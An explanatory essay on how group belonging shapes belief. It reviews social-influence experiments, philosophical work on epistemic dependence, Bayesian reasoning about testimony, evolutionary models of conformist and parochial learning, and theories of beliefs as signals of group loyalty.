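# Epistemic benefits and costs of group belonging: why shared identity can protect or lock in error

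## What is group belonging, and how can it change what people believe?

Group belonging is membership that a person considers part of their identity, such as membership in a family, trade, congregation, party or nation. It affects what people know because they learn most of what they believe from others, and they do not listen to everyone equally. Social psychologists have run experiments on this influence since the 1930s. Philosophers have approached it by asking when it is reasonable to take someone's word, and anthropologists and scholars of religion have studied it by observing communities that stayed together around a shared belief.

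Trusting one's own group can lead to true beliefs or false ones. A medical student who believes her teachers about the dose of a drug does better than one who insists on working it out alone. But if a disciple believes his teacher about the date of the end of the world, he does worse than a passer-by who ignores the prediction. Trust in the group may feel much the same to the student and the disciple, and it is hard to say what separates the good cases from the bad.

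Shared identity means seeing oneself and others as members of the same group, so that its norms (its usual and approved ways of thinking and acting) become one's own. The idea owes most to Henri Tajfel and John Turner, two social psychologists at Bristol. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), they defined a group as people who see themselves as members of the same social category, have some emotional stake in that, and roughly agree on what the group and their membership are worth. Members need never meet, so a nation can be a group. A label that outsiders apply is not enough to make people a group, though it may become enough in time if they come to accept it.

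Cohesion is how strongly members are attached to one another and to the group, and how unwilling they are to leave. People can share an identity without much cohesion. Two strangers who support the same football club, for example, have hardly any, since neither would lose much by never seeing the other again. Conformity is a shift in a person's judgement towards that of the group. It matters whether the shift is in the judgement the person states or the one they privately hold.

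### How little it takes to make an in-group

Around 1970, Tajfel tried to find the minimum conditions under which people favour their own group. He planned to start with a situation he expected to be too bare to produce favouritism, then add features until it appeared, but people favoured their own group even in the starting situation.

*Minimal Group Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the minimal group procedure. Teenagers aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group they were in, such as "overestimators" or the Klee group. They supposedly based the groups on those answers, but actually assigned them at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other people, identified only by code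 number and group. Participants could not award money to themselves.

The options were designed to distinguish between participants' motives. Suppose one option gives a fellow group member 10 and an outsider 10, while another gives them 7 and 2. The first gives both people more, but the second puts the participant's own group ahead. Both fairness and favouritism influenced the choices. However, Tajfel and Turner report that participants cared more about the gap between the groups than about how much their own group received, and would give up money for their group to beat the other one.

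The teenagers may have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, since dividing people into groups and then asking them to hand out money strongly hints that they should favor their own group. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants guessed the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always act on it. They added that even if a hint was enough to prompt competition, we would still need to explain why it did so that easily, when it could equally have prompted fairness or random choice. This reply seems fair, but participants may still have learned from their culture that groups compete.

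The finding has held up better than its explanation. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in every country they studied, though its strength varied. But Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, noticed that in the classic design everyone in the other group had also made a different choice from the participant or drawn a different lot. They ran seven preregistered experiments without groups, in which more than 1,400 participants learned only that one other person had made the same estimate as they had, liked the same painting, or got the same result from a coin flip. Participants still divided money unequally, and in the later experiments they awarded 43.1% more for sameness than for difference. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, a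 talk on the study, cautions that they do not call group identity unimportant. Still, Tajfel's experiments now look like firm evidence that people become partial very easily, but weaker evidence that a sense of membership is the cause.

Real groups are also more complicated than minimal ones. The Max Planck Society's *Breaking the 'us versus them' paradigm* (2025) describes research in two Colombian communities. Economic need affected cooperation between groups there, and the results did not fit the idea that people naturally favour their own.

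This partiality extends beyond money to what people take in. In *Mere Membership*, a review of work with minimal groups, Dunham (2018) argues that in-group bias affects many aspects of learning and memory, and that because these effects begin early in childhood, the bias tends to entrench itself.

### Three routes from group to belief

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard criticized psychologists for using "group influence" to mean several different things, and distinguished two of them. Informational influence is following others because one takes their judgement as evidence about the world. Normative influence is following them to gain approval or avoid rejection. The two usually occur together, but a person may repeat what the group says without believing it, or accept an opponent's word as good evidence without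 wanting to please them.

Deutsch and Gerard used a task devised by Solomon Asch, in which a participant matches the length of lines after hearing other people unanimously give plainly wrong answers. Each of the 101 students had 24 chances to repeat a wrong answer given by three others. Some students sat in a room with the three. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw what were supposedly the others' answers as lights on a panel. Another set of students had the same partitioned setup, except that Deutsch and Gerard told them their group was one of twenty teams and that the five teams with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets.

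Students sitting face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the others' answers, and students behind partitions made 5.92. People judging such lines alone make less than one error, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that much of the influence was informational, meaning that students took the others' answers as a clue even when they had little reason to fear ridicule. Some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, however, so a little fear may have remained. Students who thought they were a team made 12.47 errors, about half of all the chances they had, so being called a team had a much larger effect than sitting face to face.

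Deutsch and Gerard attributed the jump to normative influence, and they had some support. Seven of the 15 team members spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others, while none of the 13 in the comparison group did. But this explanation is somewhat odd because the prize was for accuracy, so a student who knowingly went along with a wrong answer hurt the team's score. Perhaps being on a team also made the others' answers more believable. Deutsch and Gerard saw no reason to expect that, because the teammates were strangers with no record of reliability, but the error counts can't show whether it happened.

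Normative pressure does not always favour the majority. When students behind partitions first wrote their own answer on a sheet that they signed and would hand in, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. When they wrote it on a pad and wiped it clean, so that nobody else would see it, errors fell only to 3.90. The expectation that people will stand by their word is also social, and here it protected accuracy.

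The third route starts from the possibility that Deutsch and Gerard set aside. According to self-categorisation theory, which Turner developed in the 1980s, people who identify with a group adopt its norms because they see the group as part of themselves and expect fellow members to see the world as they do. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) reviews the evidence and contrasts this theory with the older scheme, in which specifically group-based influence comes from the wish to get along with others and so should produce public compliance without changing private belief. On Turner's account, the group changes private belief as well, even when no one is watching.

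Spears recounts two experiments that illustrate this. In one, moderate feminists moved towards the views of radical feminists when the experimenters presented the radicals as part of the same movement, but not when they presented them as a separate camp. In the other, two men and two women, two of them British and two Dutch, discussed a series of topics. The British and the Dutch moved apart when they discussed whether British food is bad, and the men and the women moved apart over whether television should show more sport. The same four people followed the norms of different groups depending on which identity the topic brought to mind.

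It is debatable how distinct this third route is from informational influence. Spears suggests that even someone who flees on seeing a startled rabbit bolt may be relying on a common identity, as fellow prey of the tiger. If the theory covers that case, it is hard to say what would count against it, since the rabbit's flight is good evidence of a tiger whether or not the person identifies with the rabbit. It is more useful to claim only that people consider fellow members reliable because they are fellow members, before seeing whether they tend to be right.

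### Why nobody can opt out of trust

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people cannot check everything for themselves instead of listening to groups, and that trying to would make their beliefs worse. He began by listing things he believed without having evidence of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car was stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

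A layman often cannot check the evidence for even one belief himself. He has not made the inquiry, may lack the talent to learn how, cannot judge the quality of the expert's evidence, and perhaps would not understand it. But he can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. If he doubts the expert, he can ask other experts, but then he has to trust them too. Hardwig therefore concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

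Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the analysis groups spent another 60 on about a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community knows them and no single member does.

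Hardwig also held that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself. Many who accept the rest of his view reject this. Almassi argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that dropping this thesis preserves the insight about dependence and avoids the paradoxes. That seems right, at least if evidence is whatever ought to change one's confidence. Hardwig's thesis still contains some truth about double counting, because someone who already has the expert's data and can interpret them equally well learns little more from the expert's verdict.

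If trust is unavoidable, people have to decide whom to trust and how far. Group membership offers an easy way to decide, because a person who cannot assess a cardiologist or an economist can at least tell who is "one of us".

### How much one person's word should count

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the step that a piece of evidence warrants. In its odds form it reads:

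odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a neighbour says the bridge is closed, and she is right about such things 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. The chance that she says this is 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A listener who started at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or from 50% to 80%. A second listener thinks the neighbour is no more reliable than a coin toss. For him, her report was equally likely either way, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and he stays at 50%.

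Both listeners calculated correctly, but they started with different opinions of the neighbour, and group belonging can shape those opinions. If someone from the far side of town, who is just as reliable, reports that the bridge is open, the two reports cancel and the right answer is 50% again. A listener who counts only his own side's word as evidence stays at 80%, however many reliable outsiders contradict it. Echo chambers work this way, because their members have learned in advance to discredit outside voices. But if the people across town really are no better than a coin toss, he is right to stay at 80%, and a listener who weighs both sides equally discards good information from the neighbour.

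The condition "whether the bridge is open or closed" matters because a statement that someone would make either way is not evidence. A doctor who tells every patient that nothing is wrong may be right nine times in ten, but the verdict doesn't help patients learn whether they are sick, because the sick hear it as often as the healthy. Similarly, if a group member under normative pressure would say yes whatever she privately thought, her yes has a likelihood ratio of 1, and anyone who takes it for her honest judgement will become too confident.

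### What counts as a benefit or a cost

Belonging brings company, protection and help, but an epistemic account counts these benefits only insofar as they change what people believe. The simplest measure of those beliefs is accuracy, or how often they are true. A second measure is whether confidence is well judged, meaning that about 80% of the claims a person holds with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Someone who is certain of ten things and right about seven may know more than her neighbours and still be dangerously overconfident. A third measure is response to new evidence, or whether a belief changes by roughly the amount that the likelihood ratio warrants. A person can hold a true belief and still do badly on this measure if she would have kept it regardless of the evidence.

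Each measure can give one result for the member and another for the group. Suppose one villager tests a well and nine others take her word that it is safe. The nine are now about as accurate as she is, without testing the well themselves. But all ten opinions rest on a single test, and a newcomer who counts opinions will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A member can also help the group while becoming less accurate herself. A physician who keeps trying a remedy that colleagues have given up is probably wrong, and her own record will suffer, but if the remedy works, her trials may be the only way the profession finds out.

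## Why would evolution favour copying the majority and learning from one's own group?

The nine villagers who take one person's word about the well avoid the trouble and risk of testing it. Biologists call learning from other people social learning, and finding out for oneself individual learning. Natural selection favours a habit of social learning if people who have it tend to survive and leave more children than people who don't, a kind of success biologists call fitness. Fitness is different from having true beliefs, though the two often go together, because someone who is wrong about the well may die before having children.

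### Why copying fails if everyone does it

Copying others helps most when learning alone is slow, dangerous or unreliable. Hardly anyone could learn from their own experience that sunbathing causes skin cancer, for example, because the cancer appears 20 or 30 years later. Other things are easy to learn alone. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (1998) give the example of the radiator cap on an overheated engine, which people learn not to touch even if nobody warns them.

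Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a thought experiment to show that a population in which people copy doesn't always do better than one in which everyone learns alone. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, working it out uses up 0.3 of that, and copying uses up nothing. An individual learner always ends up with 0.7. A copier gets 1 if the person they copy is doing the right thing and 0 otherwise. While copiers are rare, almost everyone they can copy has worked out the right behaviour alone, so copiers average nearly 1 and multiply. As they multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and fewer people notice when the environment changes. The spread stops when copied behaviour is right only 70% of the time, because copiers then average 0.7 too, the same as everyone got before anyone copied.

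This result is known as Rogers' paradox. It isn't strictly a paradox, as Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) point out in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, but it is hard to reconcile with how well humans have done by learning from each other. Part of the explanation may be that copying lets skills build up over generations, which the simple version leaves out. Rendell and colleagues also simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals learned from their neighbours and had offspring that settled nearby, copying sometimes spread even though it left the average individual worse off than if everyone had learned alone. Under other conditions, it made the average individual better off.

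One solution is to copy first, then learn for oneself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) modelled this strategy in *Critical social learning*. In their model, it always beats plain copying and typically beats individual learning. It can lose out to other strategies if copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than individual learning, or if the environment changes very fast.

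But this strategy requires people to notice when a copied behaviour isn't working, and Rendell and colleagues assume that they can. That is reasonable for a fish trap, since even someone who can't build a better one can see that it's empty. It is much less reasonable for sunbathing or for a belief about the afterlife. If people never discover their mistakes, copying first and checking later has the same result as copying without checking.

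### Copying the majority

People who can't check the results of a practice can still see how many others follow it. Conformist transmission means adopting the most common trait (a belief, custom or skill) with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 60% of a village plants early, a newcomer who copies a random villager has a 60% chance of planting early, and a conformist has a higher chance. Social psychologists might call both newcomers conformists, but random copying leaves each trait's share unchanged, while conformist transmission makes the common trait more common.

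Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, give a simple rule for the probability of adopting a trait A when there is one alternative:

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

Here x is the share of people who have A, and f is the strength of conformity. If f is 1, people copy at random. If f is 2 and 60% of people have A, the probability of adopting A is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Once everyone has learned this way, 69% have A. The share rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the one after. With f = 2, each round squares the odds, which rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 26 to 1 in three rounds. Weaker conformity has the same effect more slowly. With f = 1.1, reaching 96% takes 22 rounds.

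The formula has no term for whether A is true. If 60% of villagers wrongly believe that a well is safe, 96% will believe it three rounds later. Conformist transmission therefore helps only if something else already makes the majority tend to be right.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, individual learning and natural selection make the behaviour suited to the local environment more common. The simulations had two to five subpopulations, each living in one of two environments that favoured different behaviours. In every generation, people first copied the previous generation, then looked for evidence of their own. Those who found clear enough evidence followed it, and the rest kept the behaviour they had copied. Next, some people moved to another subpopulation. Finally, people with the wrong behaviour for their environment were more likely to die. Occasionally, a subpopulation's environment switched.

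In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, genes controlled how much people relied on copying rather than their own evidence (L) and how strongly they favoured the majority when they copied (D). Both ranged from 0 to 1. At the start, 99.99% of people did not copy at all. Each of the 152 simulations ran for 300,000 generations, and a strong conformist bias evolved in most of the conditions tested.

In one set of runs, they varied how often the environment switched. When it stayed the same in 98% of generations, people ended up doing about two thirds of their learning by copying, and D was close to its maximum. When it stayed the same in only 70%, copying fell to a fifth of learning, but D was still above 0.8. The bias collapsed only when the environment switched in more than about 40% of generations.

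The bias also weakened when people's own evidence was almost worthless, since the majority was then hardly a better guide than a random person. It needed at least a little migration too, because without newcomers nearly everyone was already doing the right thing and it made little difference whom people copied.

Henrich and Boyd built this model partly to answer an objection from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. An earlier model had considered only differences between places. Tooby argued that conformity would be harmful when the environment changed over time, because the newly useful behaviour would start out rare and conformists would eliminate it. In the simulations, conformity did survive frequent change, but people in those runs learned mostly for themselves, which presumably allowed the majority to switch to the new behaviour. A group that conforms strongly and rarely looks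 at the evidence would still have the problem Tooby described.

### Why groups stay different

Neighbouring peoples may trade and intermarry for centuries and still keep different customs, which would be surprising if they copied at random. Henrich and Boyd imagine two peoples with different ideas about the proper bride price. Suppose that in each generation, 5% of each people take their idea from the other. The difference shrinks by a tenth per generation, and more than half of it is gone after seven. (Henrich and Boyd say it shrinks by 5%, which is right if only one of the peoples borrows.)

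Conformity can reverse this. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of the other hold a belief. The same mixing lowers the 90% to 86%, but conformity with f = 2 then raises it to 97% and lowers the other group's share to 3%. Both groups are now more uniform and further apart than before.

Henrich and Boyd's real-world example is the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan who had the same technology and lived on similar land. The Dinka kept about nine cows per bull and often ate beef, while the Nuer kept two cows per bull and rarely slaughtered them. After 1820 the Nuer began to conquer Dinka land. More than a century later, many conquered Dinka had adopted Nuer practices, but no Nuer had become Dinka.

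This is good evidence that land and climate don't determine custom, but weaker evidence for conformist transmission, because a conquered people has other reasons to imitate its conquerors. Henrich and Boyd accept that other processes may also keep groups culturally distinct. People may punish those who break norms, or switching to another group's practices may be impractical. European shipbuilders, for example, did not adopt Chinese hull designs, which many consider superior, because their skills and supplies were tied to European designs.

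Henrich and Boyd's example of arrows in New Guinea is closer to lock-in, where a group keeps an error despite available evidence against it. People on the coast had probably seen feathered arrows for centuries but did not add feathers to theirs. Henrich and Boyd consider feathers clearly better and easy to adopt in small steps, so they doubt that the difficulty of switching explains this. However, they don't report any test of whether feathers would have improved the arrows used there.

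### Learning from people like oneself

When people copy the majority, they may look to a smaller group rather than to everyone nearby. According to Kunst and Mesoudi, immigrants' values move more towards those of the host society when fewer people from their own background live around them. Learning from one's own group could be sensible if what works for one group doesn't work for another.

Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, give the example of confidently questioning someone in authority. In parts of the United States, this may get a wealthy white man out of a speeding ticket, but it could get a poor member of a minority arrested, so the poorer person would be unwise to copy the wealthy one. They used a simulation to ask when evolution would favour parochial learning, a preference for learning from people who carry the marks of one's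 own group.

They simulated 200 individuals in two intermingled groups. Each group had a behaviour that worked best for its members, and the two best behaviours could range from identical to opposite. Everyone also had a visible marker, which in real life might be an accent or a way of dressing. Each new individual looked at five random members of the previous generation. The more parochial he was, the more likely he was to ignore those whose marker differed from his. He then combined what he copied with his own error-prone judgement of what worked best.

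In Smaldino and Pérez Velilla's model, individuals whose behaviour was closer to their group's best left more offspring. The offspring inherited their parents' parochialism and reliance on copying, with occasional small changes. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla started with individuals who did not copy, and ran each version of the model 100 times for 10,000 generations.

Parochial learning was adaptive under three conditions:

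- Individual learning is error-prone. Otherwise there is little need to copy anyone.
- The groups differ enough in what works for them that copying people regardless of group often goes wrong.
- The markers are a reliable enough guide to whose behaviour will suit the learner.

When all of these conditions held, individuals came to rely heavily on copying, mostly from their own group. When the markers carried no information, preferring to copy one's own group made no difference. If the groups also needed very different behaviours, selection disfavoured copying, and individuals relied on their own error-prone learning instead.

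Unreliable markers hurt minorities most, and even perfect markers helped them less than they helped the majority. Part of the reason is that a minority member who copies only his own group may find nobody to copy. If the minority is a tenth of the population, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five people he looks at belong to the majority. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla note that this disadvantage disappears if minority members can easily find one another.

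In the simulation, copying successful people beat both random copying and following the majority when markers were reliable. But when markers were informative yet often wrong, it could leave a whole group stuck with behaviour that didn't suit it. Suppose one group is quicker to combine parochial learning with copying the successful. Its members soon find the behaviour that suits them, so most of the successful people anyone sees belong to that group. Members of the other group who copy successful people regardless of marker end up with behaviour that doesn't work for them, and would do better to trust their own faulty judgement. Becoming slightly parochial doesn't help, because the markers are wrong too often. They have to become strongly parochial before they benefit from copying successful people.

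The leading group, meanwhile, often gave up parochialism, because success had become a better guide to whom to copy than markers of similarity. If the other group then caught up, success stopped being a useful guide, and copying collapsed in the group that had been ahead. The two groups could keep trading places. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla suggest that the trap may help explain some real differences between groups, but so far it has been shown only in simulations.

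This defence of parochial learning depends on the groups needing different behaviours. For many questions, such as whether a bridge is closed, the same answer is right for everyone. In those cases, the simulation gives no reason to prefer one's own group, and ignoring outsiders wastes information.

Smaldino and Pérez Velilla mention two reasons why people might learn from their own group anyway. People who share an identity may also share interests, and so have less reason to mislead each other. People also probably don't develop a separate strategy for everything they have to learn, so a habit that serves them well in most matters may carry over to public health, where Smaldino and Pérez Velilla warn that ignoring outsiders can be catastrophic. Both reasons seem plausible, but the simulation doesn't test them.

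The simulation also kept each group's best behaviour fixed, so the results don't show how parochial learners cope when the world changes. In *When is Similarity-biased Social Learning Adaptive?*, the philosopher Saunders (2022) found that small changes to a model's assumptions can make the advantage of learning from similar people disappear. He urged caution about claims that humans everywhere evolved a tendency to learn this way. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla reply that people in Saunders's model already interacted mainly with their own group, so they got feedback from similar people without seeking it out. That explains why the models disagree, but it also supports Saunders's point that the result depends on how a population is arranged.

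Smaldino's later work suggests that the preference for one's own group may be less fundamental. In a follow-up model, described in UC Merced's *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026), people prefer to copy whichever group knows more about local conditions, which for a recent immigrant may well be the other group.

### How people copy in experiments

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, review two decades of experiments on cultural evolution. As the theory predicts, participants disproportionately favour the most common choice, although some don't. In these tasks, at least, people would have earned higher payoffs by following the majority more.

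People also seem to distinguish between the two kinds of change central to Tooby's objection. Derex and colleagues report that participants conform mainly when they move to a new group whose members have already learned what works there. They conform less when the environment changes for everyone at once, which probably makes the majority's behaviour out of date. This conformity is more selective than in Henrich and Boyd's simulation, where genes fixed one strength of conformity for all situations. But it only helps people who can tell which situation they are in, and an apprentice joining a trade may not know that its methods are obsolete.

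Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested whether conformity depends on the number of options. If 51% of people wear black shirts, that means little when the only other colour is white, but it strongly suggests that black has some advantage when there are ten colours. In the experiment, 74 participants judged which of two to six lines was longest, saw the real answers of others in their session, and answered again for money. The conformist bias grew with the number of options. Most experiments offer only two, so they have probably underestimated the bias.

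Another prediction failed when Muthukrishna and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the others' answers with random ones and told participants how likely this was. The bias towards the majority became weaker. In theory, garbled information about others should strengthen it, because a large majority is unlikely to come about by accident. Perhaps people discount information that they know to be partly noise.

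*The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* reports an experiment in which most participants did not respond systematically to social information. When learners did not know whether the people they could copy were similar to them, they ignored those people's choices, even though they had no other information. This suggests that a sign of similarity may sometimes be what prompts people to learn from others at all.

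Some other animals conform too. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026) offered almonds dyed red or blue to wild cockatoos in Sydney. Within ten days of first exposure, 349 birds had learned to eat them, almost all from other birds. Young birds favoured whichever colour others were choosing most often, but adults did not, which fits the idea that those with the least experience gain the most from conforming. Because the birds generally preferred red, a flock eating red almonds would not have been enough to show conformity, and Penndorf and colleagues had to separate the influence of other birds from each bird's own experience.

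In *The illusion of conformity*, Dubois (2026) shows that uniform behaviour can misleadingly suggest copying. She simulated groups of 5 to 20 animals that did not copy one another, under 972 combinations of conditions. Each animal repeatedly tried exploring slightly more and slightly less, and kept whatever worked best. When the animals were free to change as much as they liked, all members of a group ended up behaving alike in about 95% of cases. On average, 28% of groups settled close to their own starting average, as conformists might.

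Sometimes this happened only because the best level of exploration was close to that average anyway. But predators in the simulation were more likely to target an animal that behaved differently from the rest. When attacks were likely and escaping them substantially reduced an animal's fitness, each group settled on a uniform level of exploration, and that level differed between groups. Henrich and Boyd explain this pattern by conformist transmission.

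Comparisons of whole peoples, such as the Nuer and the Dinka, have this problem because members of each people may behave alike for fear of standing out. In human groups the danger is more likely to be ridicule or exclusion than a predator, and a person who stands out may face it even when the group is wrong. Experiments that record a person's answer before and after they see what others chose largely avoid the problem.

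## Why would evolution favour loyalty to beliefs that may be false?

Fear of exclusion can keep a practice going whether or not it benefits anyone. Suppose a village of 20 observes a fast. Each person who fasts loses 2 units of work, and anyone who breaks the fast loses the equivalent of 0.5 units for each neighbour who shuns him. If all 19 neighbours shun him, he gains 2 units and loses 9.5. He comes out ahead only if fewer than four would shun him, so at least 16 of the 19 must give up shunning before anyone gains by eating. The fast could therefore continue even if every villager privately wanted to drop it.

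Boyd and Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, concluded that if everyone punishes people who fail to do X, any behaviour X is stable as long as being punished is worse than doing X. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes their remark that it is "irrelevant whether X benefits the group or is socially destructive". X could be professing a belief, such as that the world will end in spring. But neighbours can punish only what they notice, so this better explains why people profess a belief than why they hold it.

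Punishing also hurts the punisher, since a villager who shuns a fast-breaker loses a trading partner. Villagers who keep the fast but trade with everyone do better than those who shun, so over time shunning should die out. Biologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A free rider is someone who benefits from what others contribute without contributing. One solution is for villagers to also shun anyone who keeps trading with fast-breakers.

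Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, proposed a different theory. In their simulations, individuals could belong to several overlapping groups, and could punish some free riders and let others go. Punished free riders then cooperated whenever their punisher was present. Under these conditions, punishment evolved in groups of up to 25 because punishers benefited from the work they extracted. Earlier experiments by Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, are consistent with this theory. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, participants punished as if to improve their own future dealings rather than to uphold a norm. If people generally punish this way, punishment alone will not sustain a useless belief unless someone gains when others profess it.

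### Competition between groups

Loyalty to false beliefs may benefit the group. According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups whose customs make them more cooperative or better at war grow, absorb their neighbours or attract imitators, and their customs spread with them, whether or not the beliefs behind those customs are true. Smith retells an example from Richerson and Boyd in which members of a religious group help one another and members of a non-religious group do not. People move between the two and adopt whatever is common where they arrive. Each believer would do better by accepting help and giving none, but the religious group outcompetes the non-religious one.

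Biologists have distrusted this kind of argument since the 1960s. Selfish members of a helpful group do better than the helpful ones, and selfish migrants keep arriving, so helpfulness should disappear before the group can benefit from it. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, reply that the objection fails when selection acts between groups that have each settled on a stable norm. If a group punishes people who don't help, selfish members lose their advantage. Migration also does less damage, because newcomers can adopt local customs but not local genes.

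Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested one prediction of the theory on 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, who compete for pasture and raid each other's cattle. If competition between cultural groups shaped their norms, they should be most willing to help strangers whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew asked about 49 norms and calculated what share of the variation lay between groups rather than within them. That share is 0.04 if 60% of one group and 40% of another hold a norm, and 0.64 if the split is 90% to 10%. The average across all the norms was at most 0.058 between clans of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples.

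The participants also judged 16 scenarios in which someone could help or harm a stranger. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 in the cultural difference between the participant's group and the stranger's nearly halved the predicted chance that the participant would endorse cooperating. This fits the theory, but cooperation could also be the cause of cultural similarity, because peoples who already help one another have more chances to copy one another's norms. Geographical distance had no significant effect of its own, though it was so closely correlated with cultural difference (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. The Rendille, a small people who depend on the stronger Samburu, fit the theory less well, because they were more willing to cooperate with Samburu than with another Rendille clan.

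Smith accepts that groups compete and that some replace others, as farmers replaced many hunter-gatherers. He doubts that conformity and norm enforcement have the effects the theory claims. In experiments on cooperation, people tend to copy the highest earner, who is often the most selfish. Conformity may not help even in principle, since *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which it undermines the evolution of helping. Conflict between groups probably takes 500 years or more to spread a custom, but communities can change much faster. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey were exhausting their stocks. After about ten years of trial and error, they had a system for sharing fishing rights, which they had developed without defeating or copying a rival village.

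Smith also cites a survey of 60 cultures, which found that they all consider much the same behaviour moral, including helping kin, returning favours and bravery. If punishment can stabilise any norm, we would expect more variety, unless the groups with harmful norms have already died out.

These objections are weaker for beliefs that nobody can easily check, unlike the belief that a catch is shrinking. People can also agree that courage is good while disagreeing completely about who made the world.

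### Beliefs as signs of loyalty

Tooby, in *Coalitional Instincts*, explains loyalty to beliefs without relying on whole groups replacing one another. Among elephant seals, one dominant male can keep the others from mating, even though the second- and third-ranked males could beat him if they could coordinate. Human ancestors became able to coordinate, which left anyone without allies vulnerable to everyone who had them. Tooby infers that the urge to belong comes before any agreement about policy, which is why "group beliefs are free to be so weird".

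Allies want to know who will stand by them, and saying "I am loyal" is too easy. A requirement separates loyal people from opportunists if it satisfies

cost to a loyal member < benefit of membership < cost to an outsider

Suppose membership is worth 10, and the group's requirement is a burden of 3 for a loyal member and 15 for an outsider. The loyal member comes out 7 ahead, while the outsider would lose 5 and stays away. If the group halves the requirement, the burdens fall to 1.5 and 7.5, and an outsider gains 2.5 by pretending to be loyal. If the group makes the requirement four times as hard, the burden on a loyal member rises to 12 and nobody joins. If membership is instead worth 20, an outsider gains 5 by meeting the original requirement, so a group with more to offer needs a harder requirement.

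In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, the anthropologist Sosis (2003) used a model of this kind to work out how demanding a ritual has to be to keep free riders out. The model assumes that the same ritual is less of a burden to a loyal member, which needs explaining. Believers may enjoy the prayers or expect a reward for them, while outsiders are just bored. That might also explain private rituals, which can't impress anyone. If praying alone strengthens belief, it makes praying in public easier.

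Professing a belief can show commitment to a group, as a ritual can. The main deterrent for an outsider is embarrassment, since he has friends elsewhere who will think him a fool or a bigot. A committed member has fewer such friends and cares less what they think.

Tooby argues that plain truths are useless as signals of loyalty, because any honest person might state them. If 95% of members and 95% of outsiders would agree that rivers run downhill, the likelihood ratio is 1, and you learn nothing about someone's loyalty from hearing them say so. If 60% of members but only 1% of outsiders would declare that the leader can stop a river, the ratio is 60. The claim only has to be one that outsiders won't make, so a true claim that they find ridiculous would work equally well. But it would stop working once the evidence convinced them, whereas a claim that stays absurd would keep working.

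A weakness of this explanation is that a disloyal person, such as a spy, can also recite a creed. Professing an absurd belief is good evidence of loyalty only when the speaker stands to lose something by it, for instance because their employer or in-laws are listening.

Tooby argues that groups that pride themselves on being scientific could find it harder than a church to revise a scientific claim. Members of a group united by a belief about the supernatural can change their minds about economics without risking their membership. But when a group is united by a factual claim, a member who questions it on good evidence looks like a traitor and may lose friends and job offers. Tooby offers no data for this, and religious groups do sometimes make factual claims part of their creed. His argument is still a useful warning about which beliefs a group should build its identity on.

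### When error costs the believer little

Williams (2021), in *Socially adaptive belief*, argues that social incentives affect what people sincerely believe as well as what they profess. Other people often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones, and on his account people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect them to be well received. He uses this idea to explain rationalisation, among other things, and identity-protective cognition, the hypothesis that people judge evidence so as to keep their standing in a valued group. Sincere believers have an advantage over pretenders because they have no secret to let slip. Sincerity also hides the process because, as Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* notes, nobody feels that social incentives are influencing their beliefs.

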